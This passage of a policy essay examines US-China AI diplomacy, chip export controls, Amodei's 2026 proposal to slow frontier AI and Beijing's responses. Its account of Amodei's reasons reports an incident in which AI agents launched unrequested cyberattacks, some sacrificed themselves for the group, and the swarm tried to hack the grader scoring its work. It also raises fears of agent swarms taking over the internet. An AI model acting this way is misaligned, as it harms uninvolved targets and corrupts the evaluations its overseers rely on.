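China has asked the United States and others to remove barriers to technology, an obvious request for a country short of chips. In Stafford and Trager's model, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the weaker side gets technology in return for accepting limits on what it develops. In its proposals, China asks for the technology but does not offer to accept such limits.

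China's proposals could just be an opening position. They are also public texts written largely for developing countries, most of which want more AI and would gain little from a cap on models they can't build. Asking for a cap might also have looked like an admission of weakness, as Witte feared when Russia wanted to propose an artillery pause to Austria-Hungary. Chinese officials could be more open to limits in private. So the proposals are good evidence that China isn't campaigning for a cap, but much weaker evidence that it would refuse one.

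China's requests count against the stronger form of the incentive argument, in which a widening chip gap should lead China to push harder for limits. The United States tightened its export controls several times between 2023 and 2026, though it also relaxed some. Over that period China said more about the dangers of AI, but the kind of limit it asked for hardly changed.

### The suspicion that safety means containment

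In the safety passage of his 2026 speech, Xi also called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. China had objected to technology restrictions in 2023 when discussing equality between countries, but Xi now did so when discussing risk. He seemed to accept that AI is dangerous but deny that the danger justifies withholding it from China.

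It isn't hard to see why Beijing is suspicious. Washington and leading American developers already cite national security for their restrictions on China, and an international safety regime could add to these in several ways:

- Testers could judge Chinese open-weight models too dangerous to release, which would take away one of China's main advantages in foreign markets.
- Countries could make safety certification a condition for buying chips, with standards that American companies had helped to write.
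- Inspectors checking a compute limit would learn how many chips China has and where they are.
- A pause could preserve the American lead for as long as it lasted.

Any of these proposals could come from people who sincerely worry about AI or from people who only want to hold China back, and Beijing can't easily tell which from the text alone. Soviet leaders faced a similar problem with the Baruch Plan in 1946.

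Other Chinese statements are more diplomatic. Premier Li Qiang told the Wuzhen summit that China would respect other countries' "legitimate cybersecurity concerns" while opposing a "digital iron curtain" (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, *Global Times*). In an opinion piece for CGTN, the international arm of Chinese state television, Xu (2025) presented WAICO against a background of "deepening fractures" in global technology. CGTN notes that the article may not reflect its views. These statements show that Beijing wants openness and resents being shut out. They are weaker evidence of whether it thinks American fears of AI are fake, an accusation that came up more directly after Amodei's essay on pacing.

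China also has a reason to voice this suspicion whether or not it believes it, because it wants foreign chips and gains by calling any control on them an abuse of national security. China's own proposed export controls make the complaint look selective, since Beijing evidently thinks governments may sometimes restrict AI exports. Arcesati mentions media reports that China might also restrict foreign access to its open-source models, but thinks it is unclear whether the aim would be safety or stopping know-how from leaking abroad.

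Beijing's suspicion that American safety proposals are a form of containment may be sincere even if it is also convenient, and American negotiators would have to deal with it either way. A safety proposal made alongside tighter chip controls will tend to confirm that suspicion. Beijing would find it much harder to dismiss an incident-notification agreement as containment if it required the same reports from both countries.

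### Four reasons China might care about safety

One explanation is relative weakness, as in the incentive argument. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives nearly the opposite account in DigiChina. She writes that when Chinese models lagged, decision makers saw model safety as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate applications. They began to take model safety more seriously once Chinese models approached the frontier.

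Lu's account fits the timing of Xi's remarks, but the weakness explanation could fit it too. China has been close to the United States in models while far behind in chips, and Xi may have been responding to the gap in chips. A better test would be a change in China's access to compute while the gap in models stays about the same. The American rule on remote access may bring such a change after its licensing deadline in February 2027. If China starts asking for limits on training compute after losing access to rented chips, and drops the request when the United States offers to sell it more chips, weakness would be the most likely reason. So far China has asked for early warning and testing, which would do little to slow the United States.

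Chinese concern about AI accidents is better documented than it was a few years ago. The clearest evidence is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, produced under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Its preface warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that the technology's speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. Some American researchers want to slow AI development for the same reason. Yet the framework also makes promoting innovation the "first priority".

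A government that was seriously afraid of accidents would make some sacrifices at home to prevent them. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects Beijing to require more testing before release and set stricter rules on which models Chinese companies may publish. But Xi reaffirmed support for open-source AI in July, and Lu calls China's requirements for the underlying models modest. If Beijing does start holding models back, a ban that applies only to foreigners would look like protection of trade secrets. Restricting use inside China as well, including by the developer's own staff, would be much better evidence that Beijing fears accidents.

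Domestic control is a third possibility. Arcesati notes that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in a party journal the day before Xi's speech seemed to widen the term further to include preserving human judgement and power. Someone worried mainly about political order would regulate even fairly weak chatbots if millions of people used them, and would care less about a powerful system that never left a company's laboratory. Someone worried about losing control of AI would consider that laboratory system one of the most important things to regulate. Rules for AI systems that companies use only internally could therefore help to distinguish the two motives.

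Finally, China may be seeking influence. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, and said China would help 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a plan that Chinese government departments issued on the day he spoke, for international cooperation on data, computing power and open-source AI. Lu thinks Chinese leaders have come to see that they can't credibly lead on AI without engaging with other countries' safety concerns, especially where Chinese companies want customers.

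China's pursuit of influence may even make it harder for China to propose a cap on AI capability. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that the Chinese internet regulator's July initiative on AI agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". This principle appeals to governments that don't want foreigners writing their rules. But a binding cap would have to be the same everywhere, or developers could move to the country with the loosest one.

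Xi has also talked about safety to domestic audiences, which suggests that China is not only seeking influence abroad. In January he discussed loss of control at a Politburo study session, though he was speaking about future technologies in general. A few days before the July speech, he gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference. The standards committee's framework is less clear evidence because it was written in both Chinese and English, so it may have been meant partly for foreigners.

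The desire for influence and domestic control seems to explain most of what China has proposed internationally, with fear of accidents becoming more important in 2026. China's relative weakness explains its requests for access well, but there is little sign of that weakness in its safety requests, which would burden the leader about as much as the laggard.

### The choice facing other countries

In the summer of 2026, governments had several competing forums on AI. Within about six weeks, the G7 brought the heads of frontier AI companies to meet its leaders in France, the UN convened its 193 members in Geneva, and China prepared for its conference in Shanghai (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). WAICO then gave China a permanent organisation of its own.

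Chip controls give other countries reasons to move closer to both the United States and China. Because the United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, a country that wants large data centres has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. China can't offer a full replacement while Huawei makes so few chips. China's July cooperation plan includes better access to computing power, but Chinese developers are short of it themselves.

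On the other hand, the controls make dependence on the United States look risky. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped chip imports even for many countries that had no dispute with the United States, and the November 2026 rule restricts sales to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. Anyone who has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it without further permission. *分化的南方* ("The Divided South"), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai (Cai and Guan, 2026), lists chips and compute first among the inequalities facing developing countries and treats them as a requirement for entering AI.

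The list of WAICO's members doesn't prove that chip controls led any country to join. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus and Cuba among the founders, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Iran signed two weeks later. These four already faced heavy American trade restrictions, so they had little access to lose. Brazil, also a founder, and Vietnam, which signed with Iran, are more interesting cases because they have much more to lose from a break with Washington. But Brazil joined four months before the November rule. Schaefer explains WAICO's appeal by saying that developing countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules made by institutions they didn't build. Both would be true without chip controls.

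Most countries probably won't choose one side. A government can join WAICO, speak at the UN and buy Nvidia chips in the same year, and membership commits it to little while the organisation is still settling its leadership and governance. Schaefer notes that China's earlier technology organisations were not very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes this one is making progress. If chip controls are pushing countries towards China, the new members should include some that planned large data centres but failed to get American licences.

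## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI, and Beijing's reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked American developers to slow down and Washington to tighten its restrictions on China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown that weekend. Under the incentive argument, the country that is behind should want limits on frontier AI, but China was not asking for them. The request came from developers in the leading country, together with the chip controls. China's response therefore bears on whether controls create demand for limits and whether controls and limits can coexist.

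### What changed Amodei's mind

Eight months earlier, Amodei had thought a slowdown was hopeless. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*), he wrote that if companies in democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He did not "see how we could possibly convince them to stop", because AI was too valuable to them economically and militarily and there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

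In September Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down after all. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become good at helping build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As he described it, a swarm of agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its work. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds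 of billions of dollars of damage.

He also thought researchers could make better use of extra time now than in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

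The Hugging Face attack can't explain the whole change, at least at his company. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes an Anthropic report from 4 June, the month before the attack. That report already said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, provided that leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and each could verify that the others had.

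Neither of Amodei's reasons is evidence about China. He had come to fear the technology more, and in the worked example greater fear makes the leader willing to give up more for a deal. He doesn't seem to have become much more hopeful about persuading Beijing. In the September essay, he asks democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible", and in November he still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, calls the September essay a real turn and the first time a laboratory had committed itself to unilateral measures, but considers the measures modest.

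Amodei supported export controls before he supported a slowdown. In an interview with ChinaTalk after DeepSeek's rise, he said that backing controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, had welcomed near-equality after DeepSeek. In May 2026 Anthropic was still arguing for tighter controls to secure the American lead. So Amodei added a slowdown to restrictions he already wanted, rather than proposing the restrictions as a way to get China to agree to one.

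### Three steps and a set of restrictions

| Part of the plan | Whom it would bind | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic at once, other frontier companies if governments require it | A process rule, with little direct effect on speed |
| Coordination among democracies | American and allied companies | Slows the leader |
| Global coordination | China too, if it agrees | Not specified |
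| Tighter restrictions on chips, equipment, remote access and distillation | China | Slows the laggard |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts with roughly the same access as an employee. They check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, since outsiders can't easily see what a company is training. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry.

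In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over Chinese ones allows, because beyond that point China could pull ahead.

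In the third and least detailed step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments and take the difficulty of verification seriously. Amodei acknowledges that pacing worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted Washington to refuse to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation. He wrote that these measures, done well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", which he thought would be the most important years for AI geopolitically. The November rule on remote access later met part of his request.

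Slowing both countries is less contradictory than it sounds. If the United States can slow down only by the size of its lead, chip controls that help widen the lead give it more time for safety work. But the United States then can't easily offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint, because it depends on them to make its own restraint safe.

### Whether the United States can afford it

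Amodei treats a slowdown as using up the American lead. Parrack of Forethought argues that the lead is much larger than a few months, because the real American advantage is compute. He accepts the safety case for a slowdown and asks only whether it is compatible with national security. In his version, laboratories might cap the compute they use for research but would continue to deploy AI.

The argument relies on Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory, with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, does research about 1.9 times as fast. If research speed still scales with the square root of compute at smaller amounts, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. With 57% of its compute, twice what the rival has, it would still do research about 1.4 times as fast, and its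 lead would grow.

If the US matched China's pace, it would move at a little over half its full speed, and a year's worth of progress would take almost 23 months. If dangerous capabilities are one or two years away at full speed, the slowdown alone would provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants, without using up any of the US lead.

Parrack has other reasons to think the drawbacks of pacing are tolerable. Racing has also caused setbacks. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A lead is also worth little if China can steal the models, and American laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined government. Pacing would give them time to improve their security.

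With about nine times China's compute, the United States could also deploy about nine times as many AI workers, even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. This assumes that American research is a single national effort. If several competing laboratories each matched China's research total, less would be left.

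Parrack raises three objections to his own argument, and his figures give a sense of how serious each one is.

- China might pool its compute when the United States can't. The 3.5 figure compares single laboratories. If the Chinese laboratory in the comparison holds less than about 29% of China's AI compute, a fully pooled Chinese project would have more than the American laboratory does. Pooling would be painful for China, since its companies also need those chips to serve customers. American companies would need government help to respond in kind.
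- Export controls might fail after the United States has slowed down. If the American laboratory's advantage in compute fell from 3.5 to 2, its advantage in speed would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4. Parrack's case for pacing therefore depends on the controls at least as much as Amodei's does.
- The United States might lose its lead by accident. Nobody can measure the lead to the nearest month, and current estimates of it differ by several months. If America found itself three months behind and returned to full speed, it could catch up in a little over three months at Parrack's rate. But the 1.9 assumes that both sides have equally capable AI. If better AI greatly speeds up research, falling behind even briefly could be much harder to reverse.

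The last objection seems the most serious, because it becomes stronger if Amodei is right about recursive self-improvement. That development is why he wants to slow down, but it would also make a mistake about the lead more damaging.

### What Beijing said, and when

News coverage made China's reaction look harsher than it was. Stan reported that the commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry used that language on 9 September, three days before the essay came out, in response to American accusations about distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

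The commerce ministry's statement is still useful evidence on whether restrictions rule out cooperation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In the same statement, it noted that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI, and it offered "constructive and professional discussions" on equal terms.

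China's foreign ministry gave the official response to Amodei on 14 September. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering and said that everyone should promote "open and inclusive" development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo didn't say whether China would slow down if the United States did. Beijing also saw risks in AI, however. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

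The researchers quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) engaged more with what Amodei wrote. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and said he was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic, which would benefit if China lost access to American technology. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, thought AI companies become more valuable by making AI sound dangerous, because a company that seems to hold the fate of civilisation looks like "strategic infrastructure". He added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

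Xiang's objection matters most for a deal. The plan makes sense from an American point of view, because a bigger lead makes restraint safer for the United States, but to Beijing it looks like a request to help with a slowdown on terms that include China falling further behind.

Fudan University had made a fuller case in June, against Anthropic's earlier pause proposal. It argued partly that a pause would be hard to verify, because companies can train models inside private data centres and outsiders can't easily detect a better algorithm. Anthropic had cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a reason for optimism. Fudan replied that missiles were a stable technology, whereas AI models might go through several generations during negotiations. That is a fair objection to limits on particular models, but a much weaker one to limits on compute, because chips change more slowly and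 inspectors can count them.

Fudan also doubts Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it published the proposal, and a reputation for safety helps it attract investors. It also works closely with American intelligence. Fudan cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use the company's Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let its models carry out mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous weapons, but Fudan observes that these rules protect foreigners much less. Chinese officials could therefore be wary of a pause proposed by an NSA supplier even if they think AI is dangerous.

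Fudan ends with an odd case in which an export control held back an American company. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone who was not a US national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then removed both models for all customers. Fudan suggests drily that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the pause proposal closely. The order restricted use but not research, so it fell far short of pacing.

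### Objections from American and British critics

The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls to intervene, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in the British magazine UnHerd. The charge that a slowdown would help China would be right if American companies slowed below China's pace for long enough to use up their lead. It is much less convincing against Amodei, who rules that out, or against Parrack, whose figures suggest that the United States could slow to China's pace and stay just as far ahead. Beijing did not appear to see the proposal as favourable to China.

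Other critics thought Amodei was too hostile to China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks what a Chinese "lead" would consist of and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, which also requires factories, energy and trained people. He shares the Cairo Review's worry that China might act before an American lead became overwhelming.

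Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, yet seems to assume it would obey the Chinese government. The passage Bauschard quotes largely resolves this, because in it Amodei expects Chinese projects to risk losing control of AI and fears military domination if they keep control. The question of what counts as a lead is harder to answer, and it matters a great deal because under the plan the lead determines how far America may slow down.

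A third group of critics thinks the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown probably needs China's agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

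Parrack's figures suggest that China's consent matters even if one cares only about the American lead. The United States might be able to slow to China's pace without help, but it can't stay below that pace for long unless China slows too.

In November Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's modelling suggests this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up. A six-week postponement of one large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, Anthropic has not yet given up enough to convince a suspicious rival that the American side means to slow down.

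### A cap or a frozen ranking

The September plan offered China a common pace rather than a level cap. If China accepted that limit, it would stay behind the United States, and the added chip controls could widen the gap. In the earlier example, American systems start at 100 and Chinese ones at 80, and each country may add 5 points a year. If tighter controls hold China to 3 points a year, the scores after four years are 120 and 92, and the gap has grown from 20 to 28.

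The November proposals contain something closer to a cap. Amodei would let the American government block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. If such a rule applied to both countries, it would hold the leader at a threshold until safety research caught up, and the laggard could use the time to close the gap, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Amodei proposed it as American law, and he still wanted to maintain export controls, which would keep China from reaching the threshold quickly. Lifland prefers caps on the compute used for AI research, which would constrain the United States first if they were equal in both countries.

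So Beijing's reply is evidence mainly against this particular proposal, and weak evidence even against that, because nobody with the power to make an offer had made one. Amodei runs a company and couldn't relax export rules, and the American president had dismissed the idea of a government slowdown the day before Guo spoke. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and the incentive argument implies the same unless China thinks its chances are very poor.

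The reply counts a little against the stronger claim that controls have already made China want limits. In the worked example, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning would accept quite an unequal deal. A government that saw itself in that position might at least have asked about the terms. It could also have proposed a limit of its own, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 and Japan did in the 1930s. Guo could have said that China would accept a cap if it applied equally to everyone and came with access to chips. But the Soviet Union and Japan made their counterproposals in formal negotiations, and it would be unwise to read too much into what a spokesperson leaves out of a short answer about a businessman's essay.

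On 8 December, Bloomberg asked China's foreign ministry a better question, which was whether Beijing would agree to coordinate on slowing AI. It told the ministry that Amodei opposed a pause by American companies alone but would support a verifiable global pause that included China. The spokesperson Mao Ning neither accepted nor refused, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. She spoke of improving measures against loss of control, called for "true multilateralism" and said China supported in-depth discussion of AI safety at the United Nations and other multilateral forums. This was milder than the September reply to a plan that came with tighter controls, though the autumn's diplomacy may explain the change of tone as much as the wording of the question does. A global pause would still keep countries in their current ranking, so the exchange did not test whether China would accept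 a cap that let it catch up.

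## Using chip restrictions as a bargaining tool: threats or relief

Amodei proposes asking China to help slow AI down while the United States tightens its chip controls, with no relief for China in return. Other proposals would use the controls to get an agreement. The United States could threaten to tighten them, offer to loosen them, or share chips with countries that accept safety rules. Some people reject all three because they think the American lead is itself a safety measure.

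| Approach | What the United States does with its controls | What it wants from China |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Slows China further unless there is a deal | To slow frontier AI together |
| Relief | Loosens them | A safety pact |
| Membership | Shares chips inside a coalition, denies them outside | To meet the coalition's standards |
| No trade | Keeps or tightens them regardless | Safety talks on a separate track |

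The first three depend on whether China believes the United States will carry out its promises or threats, whether the United States can reverse course if China cheats, whether China wants the chips enough to make concessions for them, and whether Congress would agree.

### Threatening to throttle China

In an October 2026 essay subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing", Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States hold off on deliberately slowing China's AI progress in return for an agreement between the two countries to pace frontier AI. They think the deal requires a threat because China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently second.

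The United States could limit China's access to compute by refusing chip licences, restricting more equipment or enforcing its existing rules properly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that if Washington policed remote access and smuggling and withdrew its licences for the H200, the American advantage in compute would double in 2027, from six times what Chinese companies can use to 12 times.

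Goldstein and Salib's 2025 DeepSeek essay had instead proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the profits, and contrasted this with restricting China's chips. They made the case again in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They thought countries had the most reason to call off the race when they were nearly tied, and restricting chips would end the tie. The two positions are compatible if the threat works, because the United States then never has to carry it out and the deal can keep the countries close. If the threat fails and Washington carries it out, the restrictions destroy the parity that was supposed to make cooperation attractive.

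The invented numbers from the earlier worked example show roughly when such a threat could work. Suppose the United States and China are evenly matched, and only the United States fears a catastrophe, which it considers 10% likely. China values the race at 50, the same as an even split, so it has no reason to sign. Throttling would cut China's chance of winning to 20% and make an even split attractive to it, but would cost the United States some amount, *c*, in lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

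Racing is worth 35 to the United States without throttling and 62 − *c* with it, where *c* is what the United States loses by throttling. Washington would therefore carry out the threat only if *c* is below 27, and above that it is bluffing. An even split is worth 50 to the United States, so if *c* is below 12, Washington would rather throttle than share equally, whatever China offers. China should believe both that Washington will throttle without a deal and that an even deal would prevent it only if *c* is between 12 and 27.

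American politics seems to contain both extremes. Many security hawks want tight controls for their own sake, while the chip industry has argued that controls reduce sales and speed up China's own chipmaking. Washington's recent actions are also mixed. In November, days before a summit, the administration acted against China with a rule on remote access, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed. But Rhodium Group describes reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List only after the story became public. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

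Throttling is fairly easy to reverse, since officials can resume granting licences. The threat would be harder to restore later if China used the time to build up its own chip production.

### Loosening the controls in return for a pact

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, favors relief over threats. The Wire China reports that, after visiting China, he argued in the *New York Times* that the chip controls had failed and that Washington and Beijing should reach a safety agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. He called the controls "an act of aggression" in an interview quoted by Domino Theory, a news site, and thought Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a pact.

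If the controls have failed, China would gain little from their removal and has no reason to concede much in return. Mallaby's evidence that they failed is that China built powerful AI anyway, but the controls could still have hurt Chinese companies. Asia Society reports that Zhipu, short of computing power, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the earlier daily number. DeepSeek's service also slowed down or failed repeatedly. AI Frontiers mentions reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s. Those companies would value relief, but Beijing, which kept most of the H200s out, would decide whether to accept a safety pact in exchange.

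Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 suggest how much relief might be worth. They compare strict enforcement with a transactional policy that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers.

| China's own chip production | US compute advantage in 2030, strict enforcement | US compute advantage in 2030, transactional policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 17 times | 5 times |
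| Grows quickly | 5 times | 3 times |

If American compute is about the same under both policies, the transactional policy would give China roughly 3.4 times as much compute in the first case but only about 1.7 times as much in the second. Mallaby's offer therefore loses much of its value if China's drive for self-sufficiency succeeds. A Chinese leader who expects it to succeed has less reason to make concessions now, while an American who expects the same should want to trade relief for concessions soon.

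Washington has also eased chip restrictions without seeming to get anything from China in return, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out about Trump's approval of H200 sales in December 2025. Trump had won a trade truce from Xi six weeks earlier without offering chips. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the easing of some chip controls and China's suspension of its export controls on critical minerals as parts of a wider de-escalation. On that reading, Washington did get trade peace in return for the chips. Beijing could reasonably expect more relief of this kind without signing anything about AI safety.

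Relief is hard to take back once the chips have arrived. China could accept a large shipment, follow the pact for a year, then withdraw and keep using the chips. Smaller shipments would reduce this risk, and renting out access to chips would reduce it further, because an American cloud provider can cut off a customer. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay that mostly defends the controls, suggests banning all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous work, though it predicts that China would find this condescending. Beijing might also find it risky, since the American government could cut off access in an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan.

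Several critics think the controls do less for American security than their supporters believe, in which case the United States would lose little by giving them up. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to smuggling, more efficient algorithms and the growing importance of spreading AI through an economy. A Brookings article written after Trump approved the H200 sales argues more narrowly that strict controls may shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit if superintelligence isn't close. The article held that AI progress had plateaued, but progress has sped up since, which makes its argument much weaker.

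### Chips for countries that accept the rules

Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Chips would be one reward of membership, much as civilian nuclear technology was under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, also raises that treaty as a possible model for AI.

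In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes a similar coalition. Its members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment and jointly deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, defend one another, and reject using AI for repression. Amodei would start with democracies and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards. Ideally, he writes, the whole world would eventually join.

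China is unlikely to qualify. Anthropic accuses the Communist Party of already using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, so China would have to change how it governs as well as how it develops AI. A coalition that asked only for safety testing and limits on training would be a more realistic offer, but it would appeal less to people who support the controls because of human rights or military rivalry.

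The offer is more credible for other countries, because the United States wants to sell them chips anyway and can stop future deliveries if they break the rules, even though it can't recover chips it has already delivered. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended replacing the AI Diffusion Rule with another system of country tiers and using chips as leverage. But a country planning data centres needs to know that the terms will last. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and thinks middle powers should be careful about depending on AI systems they don't control. The November rule has since given Malaysia and Brazil good reason to share these concerns.

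The coalition would have to bind the United States too. Amodei wants the American government to be able to block unsafe models, but unless it adopts such a rule, other governments would be accepting limits that the leading country avoids. As under Amodei's pacing plan, members that slowed down would also have to keep China short of chips while it stayed outside the coalition. The approach therefore rewards countries for joining while putting pressure on China, which might respond by strengthening WAICO, its existing rival organisation.

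### Refusing to trade the controls

Chris McGuire worked on AI policy toward China in the Biden White House and earlier on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he rejects giving China the chips to catch up in return for an agreement, because he sees that as a gamble on Beijing's goodwill. He would also keep export controls off the agenda of any safety talks.

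He still hopes for a deal eventually. He puts China eight months behind the United States and thinks it won't accept real limits while it believes it can close that gap. By ending smuggling, remote access and other loopholes, the United States could extend its lead to 18 or 24 months. China might then want to negotiate "even modest constraints" on American AI, and would be more likely to keep its promises because superior American systems could catch it cheating. In this nearly pure form of the incentive argument, the United States would keep the controls and bargain with limits on its own AI.

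McGuire admits that China would have little leverage in such talks, so it is unclear why the United States would accept any limits unless it feared the technology for its own reasons.

His account of Chinese views on arms control also raises doubts about the plan. He writes that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. Similarly, when the author of the Townhall article on Trump's prospects for a deal mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". People who draw this lesson would probably be most reluctant to sign when China was furthest behind.

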